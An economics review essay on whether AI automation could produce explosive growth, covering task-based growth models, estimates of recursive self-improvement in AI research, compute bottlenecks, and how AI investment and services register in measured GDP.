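Charles Jones, who also worked on the 2017 paper, and Tonetti have made the most detailed attempt to put numbers into a task model. In their version, firms use whichever of capital or labour does a task more cheaply. When a firm switches a task from labour to capital, the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people do.

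They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity in US private business, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth in private business since then would not have happened. A February summary of their work, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The paper, dated March, says its numbers may change.

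No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over. They call this a "heroic measurement". The estimated share of tasks automated rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum lead of machines over workers in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The historical result therefore depends heavily on a language model's estimates of how factories and offices worked decades ago.

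To project future growth, they assume that research uses ordinary output, so automating production also automates research. They set σ at 0.3 and φ at −2, and assume that population grows 1% a year and workers' productivity at each task grows 0.5% a year. They run the model with machines improving at each of the two historical rates.

| | Machines improve as in US business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
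|---|---|---|
| Remaining tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person, at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not in this century | Shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slower case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above what steady growth would have produced. Growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need a person, so people living through that period could not tell from growth figures which outcome was coming.

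Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, Φ, which combines the difficulty of finding ideas, the effect of ideas on machines and the extra investment that higher output pays for. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. In a rough version of the model, output then reaches infinity in 1/((Φ−1)·g) years, which is the 1/(B·g) formula with B = Φ−1. In the computer-industry case, Φ is 2.06, so with growth at 4.2% this takes about 23 years. The full simulation takes around 40 because the weak links must disappear first.

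The business case has a Φ of 0.95, so growth rises extremely slowly towards a ceiling of 19% a year. If the long-run capital share were 38% instead of 36%, with everything else unchanged, Φ would be slightly above 1 and growth would have no ceiling. The slow acceleration over the next few decades would be much the same, so this part of the forecast is less sensitive to the capital share than the long-run growth rate is.

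The simulation behind the 2060 date starts in 2020 with income per person already growing at 4.2%, but US output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019. The result therefore makes more sense as 40 years from whenever machines across the economy begin to improve as fast as computers have than as a calendar date. The growth path is also still changing between versions. Jones (2026) puts growth in 2040 at 13.0% in the May slides of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, up from 9.6% in the March paper.

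### Forty years or six

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a much faster explosion. It divides research into sectors whose discoveries help one another. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

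Much of the gap between six years and forty comes from different starting points. Davidson and colleagues count from when machines already do all software research, whereas Jones and Tonetti include the decades of gradual automation beforehand. Turning the six-year result into a calendar date requires a forecast of when software research will be fully automated, which the simulation does not provide.

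The assumed pace of improvement also differs greatly. In Jones and Tonetti's faster case, machine productivity grows 9.5 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity, so the ratio between them doubles about every seven years. AI software has improved much faster, by about 2.5-fold a year on one measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The economy contains much more than AI software, but in a model with a separate software sector, that sector can grow faster than the others and speed up their growth. Jones and Tonetti's model has only one kind of research, which is slowed by weak links across the whole economy.

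*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to economists taking weak links much more seriously. This seems only half right. Jones and Tonetti use the same σ in both of their cases, but growth explodes in only one. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as how complementary the tasks are. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones about how much growth will be constrained, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones expects.

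Jones's position is closer to the optimists' than the 2060 date suggests. Jones argues in the paper behind the slides that the vast majority of weak links have to disappear before growth accelerates, which delays the large gains but doesn't rule them out.

### Which work stays scarce

If weak links decide the timing, it matters which tasks they are. The economist Pascual Restrepo studied this question in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), using a model in which machines can do any human task given enough computing power. As Bara (2025) restates his definition in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of a little more of it. Growing food would probably qualify, while live theatre might not.

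In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep doing some of the rest, but their wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do their work. As computing power expands, labour's share of income approaches zero. Growth then depends on how fast the economy can add computing power and is no longer limited by labour.

Bara objects that some tasks need more computing power than others. Moravec's paradox is the observation that much of what people find hard, such as chess and algebra, is easy for machines, while what people do effortlessly, such as walking across a cluttered room, is hard for them. In Bara's example, an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing about 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

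The gap between the two dates is more informative than the dates themselves, which are affected by two problems. Bara's economy has the equivalent of only about 500,000 full-time workers, and he uses an estimate of the world's computing power per second as if it were per year. Neither problem affects the gap, which depends only on the cost ratio and the growth rate. If computing power grows 22% a year, a ten-million-fold difference takes about 80 years to close. If it doubled every year, that would take 23 years.

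He also shows that physical workers would keep a constant share of income if machines could never do some essential physical task. But this result assumes that σ between physical and cognitive work is 1, in which case abundant cognitive work can raise output without limit. With σ below 1, the same bottleneck would give physical workers, such as electricians, a growing share of income and put a ceiling on output.

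Data could be another bottleneck. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn each task from records of people and machines doing it. In this model, complementarity between tasks can help to complete automation, though one might expect it to slow the process. The economy keeps performing the tasks that machines do badly, which generates the data machines need to learn them. If tasks are easy to substitute, activity may concentrate where data is already plentiful, leaving some tasks never automated.

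With a fixed stock of capital, the last stretch of automation in this model is very slow. Once output can be invested in more capital, growth reaches infinity in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and extra data helps less and less. Unlike Nordhaus's model, this one doesn't need a σ above 1 for growth to accelerate, because machines can fully replace people within each task and eventually do so in almost all tasks.

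### What the evidence says about σ

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature review by Gechert and colleagues that puts the average at 0.3, along with newer estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. Nordhaus's estimates with steadily changing technology fall in the same broad range.

These figures are only indirect evidence about tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that are already automated and also automate new ones. Both responses raise the measured elasticity between capital and labour, so Jones and Tonetti treat it as an upper limit for σ between tasks. That supports a low σ, but the remaining range still matters. In the bottleneck formula, making tasks that account for 95% of costs free multiplies output by 3.6 if σ = 0.3 and by 20 if σ = 0.5.

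They also cite computers' share of income. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If σ were above 1, the steep fall in the price of computing should have raised that share. This is good evidence about computers as firms have used them so far, but weaker evidence about machines that can take over new tasks quickly, because rapid automation can raise capital's share of income even when tasks are complements.

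Whether AI research alone could produce an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. If good ideas can replace large experiments, the two are substitutes, and many automated researchers could speed up progress using existing chips. The two are complements if every idea needs a large test, in which case the extra researchers would mostly wait for computers.

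Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred σ from how much the firms increased their computing per employee as computing got cheaper relative to salaries. Their estimate of 2.58 implies that researchers and computing power are strong substitutes.

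Their second version uses the number of experiments close to the size of the firm's largest models, instead of raw computing power. Each such experiment takes more computing power as models grow. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

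Whether an explosion is plausible depends on which of the two versions is used. With σ above 1, AI progress on fixed hardware explodes if φ + λ is greater than 1, where λ measures how much progress rises with research effort. With σ below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. But if φ did exceed 1, even a constant number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

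The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. They consist of 27 observations from four firms, and many of the salary figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. The firms don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always one-third of what they used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This is a serious problem for the second version because it makes the number of large experiments constant, which leaves no variation from which to estimate how firms trade researchers against experiments. The first version has somewhat better data, but it leaves out the reason experiments were a concern.

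### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues take a more direct approach and ask whether today's AI systems already speed up AI research enough for the process to sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating with no more human researchers or computing power. Algorithms affect their own further improvement in two ways:

(effect of better algorithms on further discovery) + (effect of AI capability on discovery) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

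Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The first term is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so the product in the second term has to make up the difference. The loop is weak if either factor in that product is small, perhaps because experiments are scarce.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. On their calibration, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the gain has been around 9% a point since coding agents appeared. Because these gains compound, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive at that rate, while self-sustaining progress would require about four times.

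Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The effect has also been growing recently, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Engineers' reports are weak evidence either way, because people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and faster coding does not speed up research in proportion if experiments take just as long. The firms could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

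Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the loop slightly above the threshold. He applies the task model to AI research and finds that AI has to improve fast enough in two ways. It has to become able to do more of the research tasks, or people remain the bottleneck. It also has to need less computing power per task, or a fixed stock of chips is spread too thinly across the tasks. Progress on one can't make up for a lack of progress on the other.

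An explosion requires a score above 1 on both. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95% ranges of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. When he varies his inputs at random to reflect their uncertainty, 49% of draws lead to an explosion. That share ranges from 0% in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't be used to settle the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. If experiments are a bottleneck, 49% is probably too high.

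Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives similar odds, about 50%, that better software alone could sustain the acceleration, compared with about 65% for a loop through better chip technology and 80% for one through producing more chips. These are judgements rather than calibrated results, and they apply only after AI research has been automated. The order makes sense because adding chip factories relies less on finding new ideas. But factories take years to build, so the loops most likely to sustain an acceleration are also likely to be slower.

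Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might add little to world output at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising the code that trains AI systems, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A system could improve very quickly at the narrow ones without getting any better at running a hospital or repairing a roof. Limited power supplies, limited access to capital and regulation could delay broader gains.

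## How automation would appear in measured GDP

Explosive growth means growth in measured output, which statisticians estimate mostly from what people pay. An AI system could therefore improve enormously but barely raise the growth rate if people spend little on what it produces.

### From sales to real growth

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up final spending by households, firms, government and foreign buyers and then subtracting imports, or by adding up each industry's value added. In principle the two totals are equal.

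They then divide each category of spending by a price index, or deflator, to remove changes in price. If spending on computers rises 30% in a year while computer prices rise 13.1%, real growth is about 15% (1.30 / 1.131 ≈ 1.15). The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that US prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. These prices had fallen for decades until demand from AI companies pushed them up.

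A change in the price data alone can change measured real growth. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of US real growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% at an annual rate. The estimate of current-dollar growth rose by only 0.6 points, so the other 0.3 came from lower estimates of price increases. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new figures for software prices.

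Finally, statisticians combine the categories:

growth of real GDP ≈ sum of (share of spending × real growth) over all categories

Imports enter with a minus sign. Statisticians update the shares every period, so they stay recent. In the United States, BEA calculates growth between two neighbouring periods twice, once at the earlier period's prices and once at the later period's, and takes the geometric average. It then multiplies these averages together to form a chain.

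Until 1996, BEA's main measure of real GDP used the prices of a fixed base year, which can produce very different growth rates from chained weights when one price collapses. Suppose computers take 2% of spending, their output grows 50% a year, and their price falls just enough to keep that share constant. Everything else grows 2% a year. With chained weights, growth is 0.02 × 50 plus 0.98 × 2, or about 3%, every year. With base-year prices, growth also starts at about 3%, but after ten years computers make up almost half of real output and growth is about 26%. A year later it passes 30%. The same production would therefore count as explosive or ordinary growth depending on the index.

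Chained weights seem clearly better, since hardly anyone would value the billionth unit of computing at the price the first buyers paid. But under chained weights, a product whose price collapses loses influence on measured growth unless people buy much more of it.

### Two products with the same productivity gain

In this example, a product accounts for 1% of spending. Its producers become ten times as productive over ten years, so its price falls to a tenth relative to everything else. The total supply of labour and other inputs stays the same. The table shows the result for two values of the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to the lower price.

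| | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity sold after ten years | 31 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| Share of spending after ten years | 3.1% | 0.32% |
| Industry's contribution to growth, first year | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
| Industry's contribution to growth, tenth year | 1.3 points | 0.04 points |
| Total gain in real GDP over ten years | 4.4% | 1.4% |

The product's weight rises in the first case and falls in the second, as in Nordhaus's account of consumer spending. In the first case, the industry also draws workers from elsewhere, which reduces other output by about 2%, so the whole economy gains less than the industry's own contributions suggest. In the second case, some of the workers who made the product move to other industries.

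The total gain varies threefold depending on the elasticity. Even the favourable case adds only about 0.4 percentage points a year, because the product began at 1% of spending.

### What a tenfold better AI would add

AI services are probably a much smaller part of the world economy than that. The leading developers' annual sales are on the order of $150 billion. This estimate is rough because the available figures are unaudited and mostly run rates, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. World GDP is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share is about 0.13%.

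If the quality of these services rises tenfold at the same price and their share of spending stays constant, chaining multiplies that share by the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, which raises world output by 0.3%. With an elasticity of 1.5 the gain is about 0.5%, and with 0.5 it is less than 0.2%. If the whole improvement came in one year, it would add a few tenths of a percentage point to that year's growth. Doubling the sales figure would double all three results.

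By the same arithmetic, if AI services became ten times better every year and the rest of the economy stood still, 30% growth would require them to make up about 11% of world spending, or nearly $14 trillion a year. That is around 90 times the assumed sales.

The developers' sales are the right weight even though most of the benefit goes to their customers. A law firm that buys AI at a tenth of the old price saves in proportion to what it was spending on AI, and the developers' sales are the total of that spending across all customers. The economist Charles Hulten proved a general version of this in 1978. His result holds for small improvements in competitive markets, and it can be extended to large ones by tracking how the shares rise or fall.

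This calculation can miss gains from AI that its developers aren't paid for. If an AI system found a cheaper way to make steel and every steelmaker copied it for free, the gain would appear in steel output, but the developer's revenue would reflect little of it. The calculation also treats AI as a better version of something people already buy. If machines took over most paid work, their share of spending, or at least that of the things they made, would rise above 0.13%. The small share therefore limits what better AI can add through its present uses, but not what automation could add later.

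A tenfold improvement in a product adds to real output only if statisticians record it as a fall in price. If a subscription costs $20 a month before and after the improvement, and they don't adjust for quality, the measured gain is zero.

### Output that statisticians miss or record late

Many people use AI without paying for it. GDP includes the advertising that pays for some free services, and companies count the cost of providing others as an expense, but GDP leaves out most of what these services are worth to their users. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave US consumers $97 billion of benefit beyond what they paid in 2024, about 0.3% of GDP. Leaving this out makes the measured level of output too low, but the effect on growth depends on how fast the benefit rises. If it doubled in a year, true growth would exceed measured growth by about 0.3 percentage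 points.

Quality change also tends to make measured growth too low. Nordhaus gave the best-known example in a 1996 history of lighting. A conventional price index tracks the prices of the things people buy to make light, such as candles, kerosene and electricity, whereas Nordhaus estimated the price of the light itself. He found that conventional indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of roughly 1,000, or about 3.6% a year.

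Most goods have changed less than lighting. Nordhaus extended the argument to consumption as a whole and estimated that US real wages grew 40-fold from 1800 to 1992 if the bias was low and 190-fold if it was high, compared with 13-fold in the conventional figures. By these estimates, the conventional figures understated growth by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points a year. Even the high estimate would raise a measured growth rate of 3% a year to only 4.4%.

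When a business buys AI as an intermediate input, its spending does not count towards GDP directly, unlike a household's spending on a chatbot. If a law firm pays $1 million for a chatbot, value added rises by $1 million across the developer and its suppliers and falls by $1 million at the law firm. Total output changes only when the firm does more work or cuts its prices.

GDP statistics may miss gains from automation even when they occur. Suppose AI reduces the time a lawyer needs for a contract from 20 hours to 2. At $400 an hour, the bill falls from $8,000 to $800, and the lawyer has 18 hours for other work. If the price index follows the price of a contract, it falls 90% and the contract's measured real output stays the same. If the index follows the hourly rate, it shows no change in price, and real output appears to fall 90% even though the client gets the same contract. Such errors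 make measured growth too low, but nobody has a good estimate of their size for AI.

Trade in AI services is easier to measure, at least roughly. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, notes that foreign subscriptions and purchases of tokens (the units in which developers charge for AI use) are counted as computer services. In the second quarter of 2026, US exports in that category were about $22 billion at an annual rate, and imports were $19 billion. Export volume had grown 15%. If all of that growth came from AI, which Knightley thinks is too generous an assumption, it would amount to about $3 billion in an economy of more than $30 trillion.

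The last error changes direction over time. To get much out of a new technology, firms have to retrain people and reorganise work. A hospital might pay its staff for six months to redesign its scheduling around an AI system. This work is an investment, but accountants treat most of it as a current cost, so the hospital seems to be using more labour for the same output. Measured productivity growth is too low while firms are making these investments, and too high later, when they benefit from an asset that never appeared in the figures. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. After adjusting for such investments connected with computer hardware and software, they estimate that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was about 16% above the official figure.

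Brookings' *Counting AI* cites earlier research that put US firms' uncounted spending on intangibles, including brands, at about $800 billion a year as of 2003, or around 7% of GDP. BEA has since started to count research and development as investment, which has closed some of that gap. A constant uncounted share makes measured output too low but doesn't affect its growth rate. If the share rose from 7% to 10% of measured GDP in one year, measured growth would be about 2.8 percentage points too low.

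### Whether errors could hide growth of 30% a year

These errors could plausibly hide a percentage point or two of growth, and perhaps more for a few years if firms everywhere reorganised at once. To hide 30% growth, the output missing from the accounts would have to grow extraordinarily fast. If true growth were 30% a year and measured growth 3%, missing output that started at 7% of measured GDP would reach 35% after one year, 70% after two, and about 2.4 times measured GDP after five.

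Errors in price data could hide 30% real growth only if they were very large. US output grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars in the third quarter of 2026, so real growth of 30% would mean that average prices were falling at 18% a year while statisticians recorded an increase. An error that large would have to affect things like rent, food and haircuts, whose quality changes little from year to year. If it affected only 5% of spending and everything else grew 3%, the real output of that 5% would have to rise about a hundredfold every year for total growth to reach 30%.

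Comparing output with income can reveal missed sales, but not errors in price indexes or the value of free services. BEA also estimates gross domestic income, the total of wages, profits and other earnings from production. It grew 4.4% in real terms in the third quarter, close to the 4.3% for GDP, which suggests that BEA is not overlooking a large volume of sales. But BEA adjusts both for inflation with the same price index, so an error in the index would affect both, and a service that nobody pays for generates no income.

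Ordinary revisions to GDP growth are small compared with growth of 30% a year. President Trump called the revision from 3.4% to 4.3% a "massive, and purposeful error", but Wolfers (2026), in *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, counted revisions at least that large in 32 of the previous 239 quarters. He also points out that both figures are annual rates. An economy of $100 at the start of the quarter had grown to $100.84 on the first estimate and $101.06 on the second. At 30% a year, it would have reached about $106.80.

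An explosion that included factories, housing and energy would show up quickly even in poor statistics. One made up almost entirely of free digital services might not, though it probably could not continue for long without affecting things people pay for. A more likely way for AI to become far more capable without explosive GDP growth is the second case in the table, in which the figures are correct and the improvement has little weight in GDP.

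### Data centres in US GDP

So far, AI has affected US output mostly through construction and equipment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. This already exceeds spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Official statistics have no separate line for AI, and other definitions give smaller totals. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) lists $412 billion of capital spending in 2025 by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, or 1.31% of GDP.

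Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports are not US output. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, told ColoradoBiz that if a shop buys a sofa from China for $500 and sells it for $1,000, US GDP records mostly the $500 difference. Statisticians likewise add the price of an imported server to investment, then subtract it as an import.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how extra spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment affects GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, with about 90% for computers and 10% for construction. In the simulation, GDP is about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the extra spending, which is close to the 25% of that spending that stayed in the country. Adding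 the rise in share prices, which makes households spend more, brings the effect to about 0.6%. Neither estimate includes any productivity gain from using AI. Furman thinks he can see a small gain, but calls the signs debatable.

That 0.3% built up over roughly two years, or less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the extra spending levelled off at 1.6% of GDP, GDP would be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 in Furman's simulation. If the spending kept rising by half a percent of GDP each year, GDP would be about 0.7% higher.

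Much larger and much smaller figures circulated in 2025. Gizmodo reports that Furman himself attributed 92% of growth in the first half of that year to information-processing equipment and software, economists at the St. Louis Fed attributed 39% of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment, and Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put the contribution for the year at "basically zero". The estimates seem to differ mainly because they treat imports differently. Counting all equipment investment without subtracting imported equipment gives a very large share, and subtracting it may leave almost nothing.

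Quarterly figures for 2026 show the same offset. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve staff estimate that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1% annualised growth, while net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45. If the first figure doesn't already allow for imports, the net contribution was around 0.3 points. For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software and imports of computers and chips had about equal and opposite effects.

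GDP accounts subtract imports of AI equipment to cancel spending they have already added under investment. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports an estimate that these imports took about 1.5 points off US growth in the third quarter, and mistakenly concludes that AI investment is holding growth back. Measured growth would have been about the same without both the imports and the investment spending on them.

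The official figures may be slightly too low. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues that they probably miss part of the investment by the five companies building most of the data centres. If customs records include a shipment of chips that the investment figures omit, the accounts subtract the import without adding the purchase.

Imports are not subtracted when measuring world output, because one country's imports are another's exports. The extra US spending, 1.3% of US GDP, is about $440 billion a year, or nearly 0.4% of world output. This spending took about two years to build up, so data centres have added at most 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth, and less if the workers and factories would otherwise have produced something else. In the United States, some of them probably would have. Furman finds that private investment outside data centres and their equipment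 has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

### From more code to more software

Spending on data centres could boom even if AI turned out to be useless. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual order for a new general technology: it gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and only afterwards do measurable productivity gains appear. Adoption is already well advanced, with 37% of US workers using generative AI as of August 2025 (Rubinton and Patro, 2026, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*).

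Software is a good place to look for the next step, because AI has improved quickly at programming and developers leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, and measured activity by commits, which are saved changes to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

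The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% increase in coding activity led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores also received more new apps, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports 741% more code and 20% more releases. Code volume is a poor measure of progress because longer programs are not usually better. Despite the article's title, a 20% or 30% rise in releases is still a substantial productivity gain.

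Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links, since people still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and approve the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. With that value, the bottleneck formula implies that if writing code makes up half the cost of a release, free and unlimited code would raise releases by only 26%. The one-half share is an illustrative assumption, but the calculation shows that a gain of 30% could be near the limit until AI takes over more of the other work.

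Downloads may be flat because few people want the extra apps, or because attention is the scarce input, since people have only so many hours to spend on their phones. Download counts would also leave out improvements to apps that people already have, and they are weak evidence about software that companies write for themselves.

Even a large improvement in the software that companies write for their own use would be hard to see in GDP. Because this software isn't sold, statisticians value it at what it cost to produce, which is mainly developers' pay. If the same developers use AI to release 30% more software for the same pay, the dollar value of the investment stays the same. Real investment would rise only if the price index for software fell, and an index based largely on pay wouldn't fall. The gain would reach GDP later, when the companies used the better software to produce more of what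 they sell.
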